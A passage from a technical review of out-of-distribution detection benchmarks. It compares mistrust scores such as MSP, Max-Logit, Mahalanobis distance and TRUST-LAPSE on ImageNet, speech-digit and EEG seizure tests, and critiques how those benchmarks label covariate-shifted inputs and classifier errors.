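Yang, Zhou and Liu proposed adding covariate-shifted inputs to the trusted side when their class appears in the training data, a setup they call full-spectrum OOD detection. They argue that models are meant to generalise beyond their training data, so a test shouldn't reward a detector for flagging a known class in a new style.

Their digit benchmark adds 26,032 photographs of house numbers and 9,298 handwritten digits from another collection to the 10,000 held-out digits. With the same unfamiliar images, MSP's AUROC falls from 98.8% to 54.9% on textures, objects and scenes, and from 96.1% to 36.1% on letters and clothing. An AUROC below 50% means that the trusted digits usually get higher mistrust scores than the letters and clothing do.

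In a second benchmark, the classifier learns to recognise COVID-19 from chest X-rays collected in the Valencia region of Spain. The trusted side also includes 375 images from two other sources. MSP separated the trusted X-rays from CT scans and bone X-rays with an AUROC of just 21.7%. A hospital using this detector would risk flagging valid scans from a new machine while accepting images of the wrong body part.

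Yang, Zhou and Liu also offered a remedy, a score called SEM that tries to subtract an image's style. Let $x$ stand for the features in the network's last layer, $x_s$ for their content and $x_n$ for their style. If content and style vary independently, then $p(x) = p(x_s)\,p(x_n)$, and so

$$\log p(x_s) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n)$$

The first-layer statistics supply the estimate of $p(x_n)$. An unusual image style makes both terms on the right smaller, so its effect should cancel out. On the full-spectrum digit test, SEM's AUROC was 88.5% for letters and clothing and 69.7% for the other unfamiliar images, well above MSP in both cases. But when only held-out digits were on the trusted side, SEM's AUROC for letters and clothing was 93.9%, below MSP's 96.1%. A tester who used only the held-out split would have chosen MSP, even though it did worse when styles varied.

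Zhang and colleagues brought full-spectrum testing to ImageNet in 2023. The trusted side of their standard test has 45,000 held-out photographs. To these they added three sets of images from the same classes:

- 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity
- ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 renditions such as paintings, toys and embroidery
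- ImageNet-V2, the newer collection of ordinary photographs that Averly and Chao also used

The unfamiliar datasets are divided into near ones, which are hard to detect, and far ones, which are easier. *COOkeD* (2025) points out that far datasets usually differ from the training data in appearance as well as in class, which helps a detector. The table gives AUROC for three scores on an ordinary ResNet-50. GradNorm uses the network's gradients, and SHE compares an embedding with stored patterns for each class.

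| Score | Near, standard | Near, full-spectrum | Far, standard | Far, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 72.3% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 90.9% | 83.0% |

Most methods lost more than ten points on the near datasets. MOS, which sorts the classes into groups before telling them apart, lost the least, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%. The best full-spectrum result on the near datasets was 69.7%, from SHE on a network trained with AugMix, which mixes altered copies of each training image. Training on more varied images apparently made the network less sensitive to style, though it gave no clear benefit on the far datasets.

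### ImageNet-OOD

Full-spectrum tests change the trusted inputs. The opposite approach keeps the held-out photographs as the trusted inputs and chooses unfamiliar images that differ from them only in class. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) does this by drawing both sets from ImageNet-21K, a collection of about 21,000 classes whose images were all gathered in the same way. The 1,000 ImageNet classes are a small part of that collection.

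Most of the work went into removing classes that weren't really new. The researchers first dropped every class above or below a trained class in ImageNet's hierarchy, since "frozen dessert" includes pictures of the trained class "ice cream". They dropped all living things because the hierarchy was unreliable for them and lacked, for example, the fact that cattle are herbivores. They also dropped classes that a network might reasonably treat as unusual examples of a broader group it had learnt. Finally, they spent 20 hours choosing classes that people could tell apart from the trained ones by eye, and another six hours removing mislabelled images. A viola, for example, looks just like a violin unless the two are side by side, and almost every picture labelled "aqualung" shows a scuba diver.

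That left 31,807 images from 637 classes. The researchers tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks and averaged the AUROCs. For comparison, they used OpenImage-O, a set of new-class images from a different source.

| Detector | Familiar photographs vs OpenImage-O | Familiar photographs vs ImageNet-OOD | Sketches of known classes vs ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% |
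| Max-Logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 41.0% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 39.9% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 38.0% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 41.8% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 31.8% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 36.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 30.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% | 26.3% |

On OpenImage-O, the best detector, ASH-B, beat MSP by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH-B did slightly worse than MSP, and the largest gain by any detector was under one point. In an inspection of individual images, ViM tended to give high mistrust scores to pictures that resemble textures, and ASH-B to pictures that resemble text. OpenImage-O seems to have more of these pictures, which would explain why both detectors did so well on it.

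In the last column, the detectors had to assign higher mistrust to photographs of new classes than to sketches of known ones. All nine did worse than chance, and MSP came closest to it.

Sketches may be further from the training photographs than the new classes are, so the researchers also compared renditions of known classes with images of new classes at similar distances. They used a separate network, trained on other photographs, to measure how far each image was from its closest ImageNet image. Energy, ViM and ReAct were better at flagging the renditions than the new classes by a statistically significant margin, but the difference for MSP was not significant.

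In one example, a ResNet-50 recognised an ostrich in a photograph with almost 100% confidence, and MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all ranked the photograph as more trustworthy than 99% of the new-class images in ImageNet-OOD. When the researchers zoomed in, the network still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence, and MSP still ranked the photograph above 95.3% of the new-class images. Energy ranked it above only 83.7%, ViM above 61.6% and ReAct above 61.4%. One photograph is weak evidence, but the averages point the same way.

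ImageNet-OOD contains no new animals or plants, so it can't show how well detectors catch an unknown species. The networks tested are all convolutional, an older design than the transformers that many image models now use.

### The check on untrained networks

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also computed seven mistrust scores on five untrained ResNet-50 networks with random weights. These networks had not been trained on any images, so each score should do about as well as chance at separating ImageNet photographs from any other set, with an AUROC of about 50%.

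New-class images from ImageNet-OOD came out near 50%. Severely blurred photographs were above 50%, so the detectors flagged them as unfamiliar. Noisy photographs were below 50%, which means the detectors treated them as more familiar than the originals. Renditions also tended to fall below 50%. Two other network designs gave similar results, except for ViM on one of them.

These departures from 50% can't reflect anything the network has learnt about objects. Blur and noise change the size and spread of the numbers passing through almost any network, and the scores respond to that. A high AUROC on blurred images is therefore no evidence that a detector's score reflects what the model has learnt. The check doesn't prove that a trained network's score has the same flaw, because training could in principle remove this sensitivity. The result near 50% on ImageNet-OOD suggests that the dataset's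 new classes don't differ from the familiar ones in such superficial ways.

### Where Max-Logit's gain comes from

Max-Logit trusts an input more when its largest logit is higher. It beat MSP by 0.7 points on ImageNet-OOD, and the researchers asked which images were responsible. AUROC on familiar and new-class images is a weighted average over the familiar images that the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong:

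$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{right}} + (1-a) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here $a$ is the classifier's accuracy on familiar images. Max-Logit was slightly worse than MSP at separating correctly classified images from new classes (86.3% compared with 86.9%), but much better at separating misclassified images from new classes (61.8% compared with 54.7%). At an accuracy of 76%, typical of a ResNet-50, the formula gives 80.4% for Max-Logit and 79.2% for MSP.

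Max-Logit ranked the new-class images almost exactly as MSP did, so its whole gain over MSP comes from giving lower mistrust to familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. As a result, it was worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones on familiar images, with an AUROC of 77.7% compared with 86.4% for MSP.

The digit recogniser shows how this can happen. Suppose a mumbled "nine" gives logits of 10 for both "five" and "nine" and 0 for the rest, while "left" gives a logit of 6 for "five" and 0 for everything else. The top probability is about 50% for the mumbled digit and 98% for "left", so MSP flags the mumbled digit first. The largest logits are 10 and 6, so Max-Logit flags "left" first. Max-Logit is better for finding new words, but it gives a higher trust score to a prediction that has an even chance of being wrong.

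### Shifted inputs that the model gets wrong

Full-spectrum detection counts every covariate-shifted image of a known class as trusted, even if the classifier gets it wrong. Zhang and colleagues argue against flagging such images because a person sorting dogs from cars wouldn't call a blurry dog something unknown, and because a system that withholds its prediction on every unusual dog wastes the classifier's ability to generalise. Li and colleagues likewise note that a model that copes with mild covariate shift may be preferable in many applications to one that merely detects it.

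*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), by contrast, treats covariate-shifted images as inputs to detect, because they may lead to unreliable predictions. A detector's flags on the same blurred photographs can therefore count as successes in one paper and false flags in another.

Averly and Chao showed that real classifiers get only some shifted images right. In Zhang and colleagues' full-spectrum test, ResNet-50's accuracy on the "trusted" images was 54.4%, down from 76.2% in the standard test, so nearly half of those images had wrong predictions.

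A perfect error monitor would give the misclassified trusted images the same high mistrust as the new classes, so its AUROC would be $0.544 + 0.456/2$, or 77%, compared with 88% on the standard test. Since even a monitor that made no mistakes would lose about 11 points when the shifted images were added, the 15-point fall for MSP isn't all due to detectors recognising datasets.

The results for sketches need the same caution. When Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky counted misclassified sketches as inputs to flag, MSP's AUROC rose from 46.4% to 76.8%, although its scores hadn't changed. Much of its apparent failure had come from correctly giving high mistrust scores to sketches that the networks got wrong. The newer detectors improved too, but MSP remained the best of the nine.

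Arguably, neither policy should be the only test. A full-spectrum AUROC measures how well a detector separates new classes from new styles, which matters if the operator will use the flagged images to find new classes. The model-based definition is more suitable for an operator who wants to stop errors.

### Unusual but valid inputs

Flagging a correctly classified image is an error under both the class-based and the model-based definition. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky set each detector's threshold to catch 75% of the new-class images, then measured how many correct predictions it flagged.

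| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Max-Logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| ReAct | 27.1% | 73.5% | 68.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.0% | 91.7% | 80.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |

This is the strongest evidence that false flags concentrate on unusual inputs, because the classifier had classified all of these images correctly. MSP flagged renditions more than twice as often as ordinary photographs, and ViM flagged them three times as often. Max-Logit and MSP look equally good on ordinary photographs but differ by 12 to 17 points on the other images.

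An overall rate can hide this. If renditions made up 5% of a system's correctly classified inputs and ordinary photographs made up the rest, ViM would flag 24.5% of those inputs, only about two points more than if there were no renditions. The same could happen with speakers who have a rare accent, or with hospital patients who have older scans or an uncommon body shape.

A tester can check for this by reporting the false-flag rate separately for each group of valid inputs, using enough correctly classified examples of each. The tester has to think of the groups in advance. The corruptions and art styles in the ImageNet tests are convenient examples, but they don't cover every way a valid input can be rare.

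### When the unknown images contain known classes

Errors in the unfamiliar half of a test can also penalise a detector for trusting sound predictions. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, found this problem in the standard benchmark for object detection, where a network draws a labelled box around each object in an image. The benchmark counts every box drawn on its unfamiliar images as a mistake, because it wrongly assumes that those images contain none of the classes the network was trained on.

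The assumption was false. Montoya and colleagues found 106 images containing people or parts of people, 142 containing dining tables and four containing other known classes. The original labels often left these objects out. For example, a picture of a laid table might have labels for the forks and food but not the table.

If the network draws a correct box around one of these people, a good mistrust score leaves it unflagged, and the benchmark counts this as a miss. Suppose a tenth of the boxes on the unfamiliar images are correct. A perfect mistrust score would tie them with the trusted boxes and get an AUROC of 95%, while a rule that identified each image's dataset would get 100%. Contamination therefore rewards recognising the dataset, as an overly easy trusted set does.

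Image classification has had similar problems. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky point out that one well-known set of "new" classes includes pastry dough, although "dough" is an ImageNet class. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from one unfamiliar dataset and 1,305 from another because they overlapped with the training classes.

Montoya and colleagues removed the overlapping images, added new ones and checked them by hand, which gave a benchmark of 7,767 images. They also criticised how the old benchmark handled objects that the network overlooks. In one set, the network drew no boxes on 59% of the images. The AUROC calculation excluded those images, so the score couldn't reflect the unknown objects in them.

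### Newer detectors and pretrained encoders

The results from 2022 and 2023 mostly concern networks trained on a single labelled dataset. Encoders pretrained on far larger collections do much better on standard tests. In *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026), MSP with the DINOv2 encoder averaged 95.6% AUROC on a 200-class version of ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues had reported 83.3% on the near datasets and 90.1% on the far ones for MSP with a small network trained on those classes. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average of 99% for Mahalanobis distance with DINOv3, a newer encoder, without using class labels.

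Those tests used only familiar data as the inputs that should stay trusted, so they can't show whether the detectors would accept a sketch. There is less evidence from full-spectrum tests. Zhang and colleagues found that DINOv2 beat a network of the same design trained only on ImageNet on both kinds of test. CLIP was better on the far datasets but not consistently on the near ones.

More recent detectors haven't closed the gap by themselves. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) compared existing detectors in a full-spectrum test on ImageNet, using a vision transformer. Nine of them had average AUROCs between 62% and 71%. On the hardest set of new classes, eight of the nine scored between 47% and 53%, about chance.

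Detectors built on vision-language models have this problem too. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that covariate shift spread out the scores of known classes and moved some of them closer to the scores of unknown classes. The effect varied by method. The best method, NegPrompt, accepted all the example pictures of pianos in unfamiliar styles with high confidence.

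A detector that works well on one network may not work well on another. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) found that ASH-S, a close relative of ASH-B, had an AUROC of 89.7% on a ResNet-50 but 22.7% on a vision transformer. ASH-S rescales the embedding by a ratio that assumes its values are never negative, but many modern networks can produce negative values. The paper's own method doesn't need this assumption, and it scored 86.6% on the ResNet-50 and 81.5% on the vision transformer.

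Flagging shifted data and keeping sound predictions trusted may also conflict during training. In many well-trained classifiers, the embeddings of each class shrink towards a single point, an effect called neural collapse. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) cites work by Harun and colleagues in which stronger collapse improved the detection of unfamiliar data but hurt generalisation to it. Tight clusters leave more empty space where a new class can be detected, but a known class in a new style may land there too. Training a network to do well on the standard test could therefore produce a model that handles fewer shifted inputs correctly.

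## The TRUST-LAPSE tests on speech, images and brain recordings

A detector that recognises datasets will flag a known class when it comes from a new source. Bhaskhar and colleagues designed a test to identify such detectors. They also designed a score, TRUST-LAPSE, to pass that test. TRUST-LAPSE first computes a mistrust score for each input, then compares runs of recent scores with scores from the training data to detect drift in a stream. The tests described here concern the first stage.

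### From an embedding to a mistrust score

The first stage needs only the trained network and a sample of its training data. The operator randomly picks a small share of the training examples from each class, runs them through the encoder and stores the embeddings. Bhaskhar and colleagues call this sample the coreset. Shrinking the coreset from all the training data to 2% of it lowered AUROC from 74.0% to 73.9% on speech and from 86.6% to 85.8% on photographs.

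Each new input then gets a distance and a similarity. The distance is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, using a separate covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ for each class instead of the single matrix that Lee and colleagues used.

Suppose the embeddings of "one" have a standard deviation of 1 along some axis and those of "five" have a standard deviation of 3. A displacement of 3 along that axis adds 9 to the distance from "one" but only 1 to the distance from "five". A shared matrix would add 1.8 in both cases, which understates the distance from "one" and overstates the distance from "five".

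However, each matrix has to be estimated from fewer examples. Two percent of CIFAR-10's training images is 100 per class. A covariance matrix computed from 100 embeddings has no inverse if the embeddings have 100 or more dimensions, so the developer would have to shorten the embeddings or adjust the matrix.

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the new embedding and the stored embedding closest to it in direction:

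$$\text{sim}(x) = \max_i \, \frac{h(x) \cdot h(x_i)}{\lVert h(x) \rVert \, \lVert h(x_i) \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. The embeddings (1, 2) and (10, 20) are far apart but have a similarity of 1, so the similarity can be high even when the distance gives reason for distrust.

The mistrust score is the product of distance and similarity, which Bhaskhar and colleagues describe as a logical "and". Taken literally, this formula doesn't work, because unfamiliar inputs have a higher distance but a lower similarity. A familiar recording with a distance of 4 and a similarity of 0.9 would score 3.6, and so would an unfamiliar one with a distance of 12 and a similarity of 0.3. Bhaskhar and colleagues mention in an appendix that they normalised the two numbers before multiplying, which presumably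 included reversing the similarity. If one minus the similarity is used instead, the two recordings score 0.4 and 8.4.

On that reading, the score is high only if an input is both far from every class and unlike every stored example. A single stored example that points in the same direction as the input pulls the score close to zero. Some false flags are therefore easy to fix, and Bhaskhar and colleagues suggest adding a few representative examples to the coreset when the system keeps flagging inputs that should be trusted. But one badly chosen example would also lower the mistrust score of every input that resembles it.

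### Results in three domains

The speech recogniser learnt the ten digits from Google Speech Commands, a collection of one-second recordings, and got 85% of new recordings of them right. The inputs to flag were recordings of 25 other words from the same collection, such as "yes", "left" and "bird".

The second task was to detect seizures in electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The network's design came from *Weak supervision as an efficient approach for automated seizure detection in electroencephalography* (Saab, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020). The network learnt from 60-second clips of Stanford patients aged 20 to 60. The trust scores were meant to flag clips from a nearby children's hospital and from Temple University Hospital, which has different patients and equipment.

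The third task used a CIFAR-10 photograph classifier, with photographs of house numbers as the inputs to flag.

Bhaskhar and colleagues compared TRUST-LAPSE with six baselines: MSP, predictive entropy, ODIN, test-time dropout, Mahalanobis distance with a shared covariance matrix, and a score called KL-uniform here. KL-uniform measures how far the class probabilities are from being all equal and gives higher mistrust when they are closer to equal. The figures are averages over five runs.

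| Score | Speech: AUROC | Speech: FPR80 | EEG: AUROC | EEG: FPR80 | Images: AUROC | Images: FPR80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 62.6% | 51.5% | 35.8% | 75.4% | 76.0% | 35.8% |
| Predictive entropy | 61.5% | 51.5% | 39.3% | 74.2% | 76.1% | 35.7% |
| KL-uniform | 55.3% | 57.9% | 39.0% | 71.9% | 77.5% | 34.7% |
| ODIN | 46.6% | 71.2% | 32.5% | 79.0% | 74.8% | 40.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 68.0% | 52.0% | 63.3% | 52.5% | 73.8% | 47.7% |
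| Test-time dropout | 64.9% | 52.3% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 71.6% | 49.4% |
| TRUST-LAPSE | 73.9% | 43.9% | 77.1% | 33.5% | 81.4% | 31.1% |

TRUST-LAPSE was the best in every column, but its false-flag rates are high. FPR80 is very probably the false-flag rate at the threshold that catches 80% of the inputs to flag. To catch 80% of stray words, a user of the digit recogniser would therefore also have to check 44 of every 100 digits. If 100 of 1,000 recordings were stray words, the system would flag 80 of them along with 395 digits, so only about one flag in six would be correct.

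The seizure detector would flag about a third of the clips from the kind of patient it was trained on, or about 480 of the 1,440 one-minute clips in a 24-hour recording. The image classifier would flag 31 of every 100 familiar photographs. These rates seem high enough to cause the algorithm aversion that Bhaskhar and colleagues warn about.

The results and the abstract report different leads over the baselines. In the results, the lead over the best baseline for each task is 5.9 points on speech, 12.4 on EEG and 3.9 on images. The abstract gives a lead of "over 10 points" and an AUROC on images of 84.1%, which is probably 81.4% with two digits swapped. *Trust Me Not*, a shorter presentation of the same work, repeats both of the abstract's figures.

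The claim of ten points may come from an earlier version of the paper, *TRUST-LAPSE* (Bhaskhar, Rubin and Lee-Messer, 2022), which called test-time dropout the strongest baseline. In the table, TRUST-LAPSE leads dropout by 9.0, 12.4 and 9.8 points, an average of just over ten. But dropout was the strongest baseline only on EEG, and the weakest on images.

The lead on images is also uncertain. Across the five runs, AUROC had a standard deviation of 5.2 points for KL-uniform and 1.9 for TRUST-LAPSE. If the runs were independent, the 3.9-point lead has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so it could be due to chance. The leads on speech and EEG are much larger than the variation between runs.

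The researchers used one common setting for ODIN in all three tasks, which put it at a disadvantage. They did this to avoid tuning it on examples of the inputs it was meant to flag, but this choice may explain why ODIN did worse than chance on speech.

### Relabelling the digits

The relabelling test adds a second collection of spoken digits, the Free Spoken Digit Dataset, and evaluates the score on the same recordings under two sets of labels. Under the semantic split, digits from both collections should be trusted and the 25 other words flagged. Under the dataset split, only digits from Speech Commands should be trusted, and everything else should be flagged, including the second collection's digits.

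The two splits differ only in which side the second collection's digits are on. If a score's AUROC rises when these digits move to the flagged side, the score must have rated them closer to the inputs to flag than to the familiar digits. A score that depends on the spoken word should do well on the semantic split and worse on the dataset split.

| Score | Semantic split | Dataset split | Change |
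|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 62.1% | 81.8% | +19.7 |
| Predictive entropy | 61.1% | 82.1% | +21.0 |
| KL-uniform | 55.0% | 80.6% | +25.6 |
| ODIN | 46.6% | 67.5% | +20.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 67.6% | 49.5% | −18.1 |
| Test-time dropout | 64.4% | 82.1% | +17.7 |
| TRUST-LAPSE | 73.9% | 50.6% | −23.3 |

Five of the six baselines were much better at picking out one collection than the digits, which suggests that scores can distinguish datasets in both speech and images.

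Plain Mahalanobis distance shows the same pattern as TRUST-LAPSE. Its AUROC was 6.3 points lower on the semantic split, but it too was close to 50% on the dataset split. The use of distances between embeddings, rather than anything specific to TRUST-LAPSE, seems to distinguish the scores that passed.

Bhaskhar and colleagues treat a lower figure on the dataset split as better, which is only roughly right. A useless score gets 50% on both splits, so a low figure on the dataset split is a good sign only alongside a high one on the semantic split. The ideal figure also depends on the mixture of recordings. An ideal score would rank every stray word above every digit and wouldn't distinguish the two collections. On the dataset split, its comparisons between digits would be no better than chance, so it would get 75% if the flagged side had equal numbers of words and digits. It would get 50% only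 if the flagged side had no words.

TRUST-LAPSE's 50.6% is therefore surprisingly low for a score that can separate stray words from familiar digits. Either the second collection's digits made up nearly all of the flagged side, or TRUST-LAPSE gave them higher trust scores than digits from the collection it was trained on. Bhaskhar and colleagues don't report how many recordings of each kind they used, so it isn't clear which.

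### The missing accuracy figure

The relabelling test assumes that the recogniser gets the second collection's digits right. Bhaskhar and colleagues write that the recogniser "generalizes well" to these digits but give no accuracy. If it got 85% of them right, as it did with its own digits, the baselines should not have given them high mistrust scores. If it got only 50% right, a good monitor should give them higher mistrust scores on average, and some of the apparent failures would be successes under the model-based definition.

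In another experiment, they trained a small two-layer network on the much smaller second collection. It got 97% of that collection's test digits right but only 42% of the digits from Speech Commands. TRUST-LAPSE gave the Speech Commands digits higher mistrust scores, so an operator without labels for those recordings would have had a warning that the 97% was misleading.

This result is useful, but the evidence is a plot of the scores, with no AUROC or false-flag rate. A system that flagged all the Speech Commands digits would also withhold the 42% of predictions that were correct.

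In both experiments, a network received spoken digits from a collection it had not been trained on. Success meant trusting them in the first experiment and flagging them in the second. The speakers said the same ten words in both, so a score that depended only on the spoken word could not have succeeded in both. Only a difference in accuracy would justify treating the two cases differently, and the published results include the accuracy for only one.

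The researchers also trained the small network on Speech Commands, where it got 75% of unseen digits right. With this network, the TRUST-LAPSE scores for stray words and digits overlapped, so the method could not separate them. The researchers conclude that the score depends heavily on the quality of the encoder.

### Trucks, streetcars and letters

For a similar test on photographs, Bhaskhar and colleagues trained a classifier on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, leaving out airplanes, birds and dogs. They then tested it on those three classes and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes. They argue that a monitor should trust the classifier's predictions on pickup trucks and streetcars, which are not trained classes but resemble "truck" and "automobile", and should flag airplanes and aquarium fish, which resemble none of the seven.

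The table gives the AUROC for separating each class from familiar photographs. By the researchers' reasoning, it should be low in the first two columns and high in the last two.

| Score | Pickup truck | Streetcar | Airplane | Aquarium fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.4% | 76.7% | 89.1% | 89.3% |
| Predictive entropy | 79.1% | 76.8% | 89.4% | 89.7% |
| KL-uniform | 69.8% | 76.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
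| ODIN | 81.5% | 78.5% | 89.3% | 88.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 69.1% | 65.6% | 65.8% | 70.5% |
| Test-time dropout | 94.2% | 83.8% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| TRUST-LAPSE | 68.8% | 75.7% | 90.2% | 91.1% |

Mahalanobis distance passed the speech test but hardly distinguishes the two pairs here. The average gap between the pairs is nearly the same for TRUST-LAPSE (18.4 points) and KL-uniform (18.1 points). KL-uniform had the largest rise on the speech test, so a score that seems to respond to content in one domain may respond to the dataset in another.

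Whether a monitor should trust the label "truck" for a pickup truck is debatable. Many users would accept it, but a user who needs to tell pickups from lorries would not. The results also don't include the classifier's labels for these images. If it labeled some of the streetcars "ship", a monitor was right to flag those. Even TRUST-LAPSE gave pickup trucks higher mistrust than familiar photographs more than two thirds of the time.

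The choice of labels affects which score performs best. With every CIFAR-100 class on the flagged side, test-time dropout had an AUROC of 92.5% and TRUST-LAPSE 86.6%. At an 80% detection rate, dropout had a false-flag rate of 4.9% and TRUST-LAPSE 23.9%, so somebody using TRUST-LAPSE would have to check many more photographs unnecessarily. Similar classes like pickup trucks can't be the only reason for the gap, since dropout was also better at flagging airplanes and fish.

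The researchers ran a third version of the test on handwritten digits. One network learnt all ten digits, and another learnt all except 2, 3 and 5. The inputs that should be flagged included pictures of clothing, Japanese characters and handwritten letters. Some letters look like digits ("o" like 0, "z" like 2), so the researchers computed AUROC with and without those letters.

For the ten-digit network, leaving these letters out raised AUROC from 96.1% to 98.6% for TRUST-LAPSE and from 96.3% to 97.6% for dropout. For the seven-digit network, AUROC rose from 97.5% to 99.0% for TRUST-LAPSE and from 97.6% to 98.4% for dropout. Every baseline improved as well, so the lookalike letters were harder to flag than the rest with all the scores.

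Leaving out digits is a good idea because the missing digits come from the same collection as the trained ones, so a detector can't pick them out by their source. However, the published figures don't separate the missing digits from the clothing and the letters. The seven-digit network also wasn't trained on 2 or 5, so "z" and "s" no longer resembled any trained class and there was less reason to exclude those letters.

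### Which part of the score does the work

Bhaskhar and colleagues also tested the parts of TRUST-LAPSE separately. For images, the semantic split apparently leaves out classes that resemble a trained one, and the dataset split requires the score to flag them too. The table gives AUROC on the semantic split, then on the dataset split.

| Score | Speech | CIFAR | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
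| Distance, shared covariance | 65.8% / 48.0% | 96.2% / 69.4% | 95.1% / 91.9% |
| Distance, class-wise covariance | 72.8% / 50.2% | 98.0% / 83.2% | 96.2% / 94.8% |
| Cosine similarity | 65.8% / 81.7% | 98.4% / 88.0% | 98.9% / 97.0% |
| Product (TRUST-LAPSE) | 73.9% / 50.6% | 98.9% / 87.5% | 99.0% / 97.4% |

On speech, giving each class its own covariance matrix raised AUROC on the semantic split by 7.0 points. Multiplying by cosine similarity added only 1.1, so a developer who cared only about speech could leave it out and lose very little. Cosine similarity alone behaved like the baselines that failed the relabelling test.

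On images, cosine similarity did better than distance on the semantic split, and their product did slightly better still. But the product also had a higher AUROC than distance alone on the dataset split, which is worse by the researchers' standard. On handwritten digits, the product's AUROC was the highest of the four. The researchers' standard is doubtful here, because most images on the flagged side of the dataset split are new and a good score should flag them.

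The best argument for using the product is that a developer may not know in advance which part suits a new domain. On the semantic split, the product slightly outperformed the better of its two parts in all three domains, and on speech it avoided the similarity's sensitivity to the dataset. Still, the 98.9% on CIFAR is hard to reconcile with the 90.2% and 91.1% that TRUST-LAPSE got on airplanes and fish, two of the clearest cases of new content.

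### Recordings from other hospitals

TRUST-LAPSE had its largest lead in the EEG test, which counted every clip from the other two hospitals as an input to flag. But the network only has to answer seizure or no seizure, and one of those answers is right for every clip from any hospital. In the speech test, Bhaskhar and colleagues called it "a critical failure" when baselines treated a second speech collection in this way. A score that recognised Temple's equipment would do well on the EEG test without indicating which predictions were wrong.

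Equipment may partly explain why clips from the children's hospital had scores closer to Stanford's than clips from Temple did. The children's hospital has equipment similar to Stanford's and differs mainly in its patients' ages, while Temple differs in both equipment and patient age. Differences between the patients could also explain the pattern.

Flagging the children's recordings may still be justified. In *Towards trustworthy seizure onset detection using workflow notes*, Saab, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that a later network's AUROC for detecting seizures was 6.5 points lower at the children's hospital than at the adult one. Their network had learnt from both hospitals, so one trained only on adults might do worse on children. But a drop of that size doesn't mean most predictions about children are wrong.

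The gap also depended on how Saab and colleagues trained the network. When they trained it to recognise 25 other features of the recordings as well as seizures, its AUROC at the children's hospital rose by 8.3 points. A monitor that flagged every child would then raise more false flags on the same patients. A hospital that only wants to keep the system from being used on children can check each patient's age, which is more reliable than any score based on embeddings.

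The baselines' results are hard to interpret for a similar reason. MSP had an AUROC of 35.8%, which means the network was usually more confident about clips from the other hospitals than about Stanford's. The network may have been overconfident about those clips, or they may have been easier, for example because more of them showed calm, ordinary brain activity. The accuracy at each hospital would help show which explanation is right, but the results don't include it.

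Differences between patients can also cause problems. Conformal methods output a set of possible answers that should contain the right one at a guaranteed rate. Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested these methods on EEG seizure classification. They report that shifts between patients violate the assumptions behind this guarantee, so the sets miss the right answer too often. A false-flag threshold set on one group of patients relies on a similar assumption, so it may not hold for the next group, even in the same hospital.

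### Later use and replication

The EEG work began with *Knowing When You Don't Know* (Bhaskhar, Rubin and Lee-Messer, 2020), which used Mahalanobis distance alone on recordings from the same three hospitals. TRUST-LAPSE later became part of Bhaskhar's doctoral thesis, *Robust, data-efficient, and trustworthy medical AI* (2023). No independent group appears to have published a replication.

A full replication would be difficult. Bhaskhar and colleagues describe the code as publicly available in the published paper, but in late 2025 their repository page still carried a 2023 notice that they were preparing it for release. The recordings from Stanford and the children's hospital are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the EEG test. But both speech collections are public, so anyone who trained a similar recogniser could measure its accuracy on the second one.

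## Counting the classifier's own mistakes

The TRUST-LAPSE speech test treated every digit from Speech Commands as one the score should trust, although the recogniser got only about 85% of them right. Flagging one of the other 15% is useful, but the test counts it as a false flag. At the threshold that caught 80% of stray words, the score flagged 43.9% of the digits. If the flagged digits included all the misheard ones, the score flagged about 34% of the correct predictions, and if they included none, about 52%. The published figures don't show where in that range the true rate lies.

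Most tests on new classes reward a score for trusting familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong, which is how Max-Logit beat MSP on ImageNet-OOD. A tester can avoid this flaw by counting those inputs among the ones to flag or by leaving them out. A tester can also measure how often the accepted predictions are wrong, as is usual in selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to predict.

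### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system accepts the prediction. Selective risk is the error rate on those accepted inputs. With $E = 1$ for a wrong prediction,

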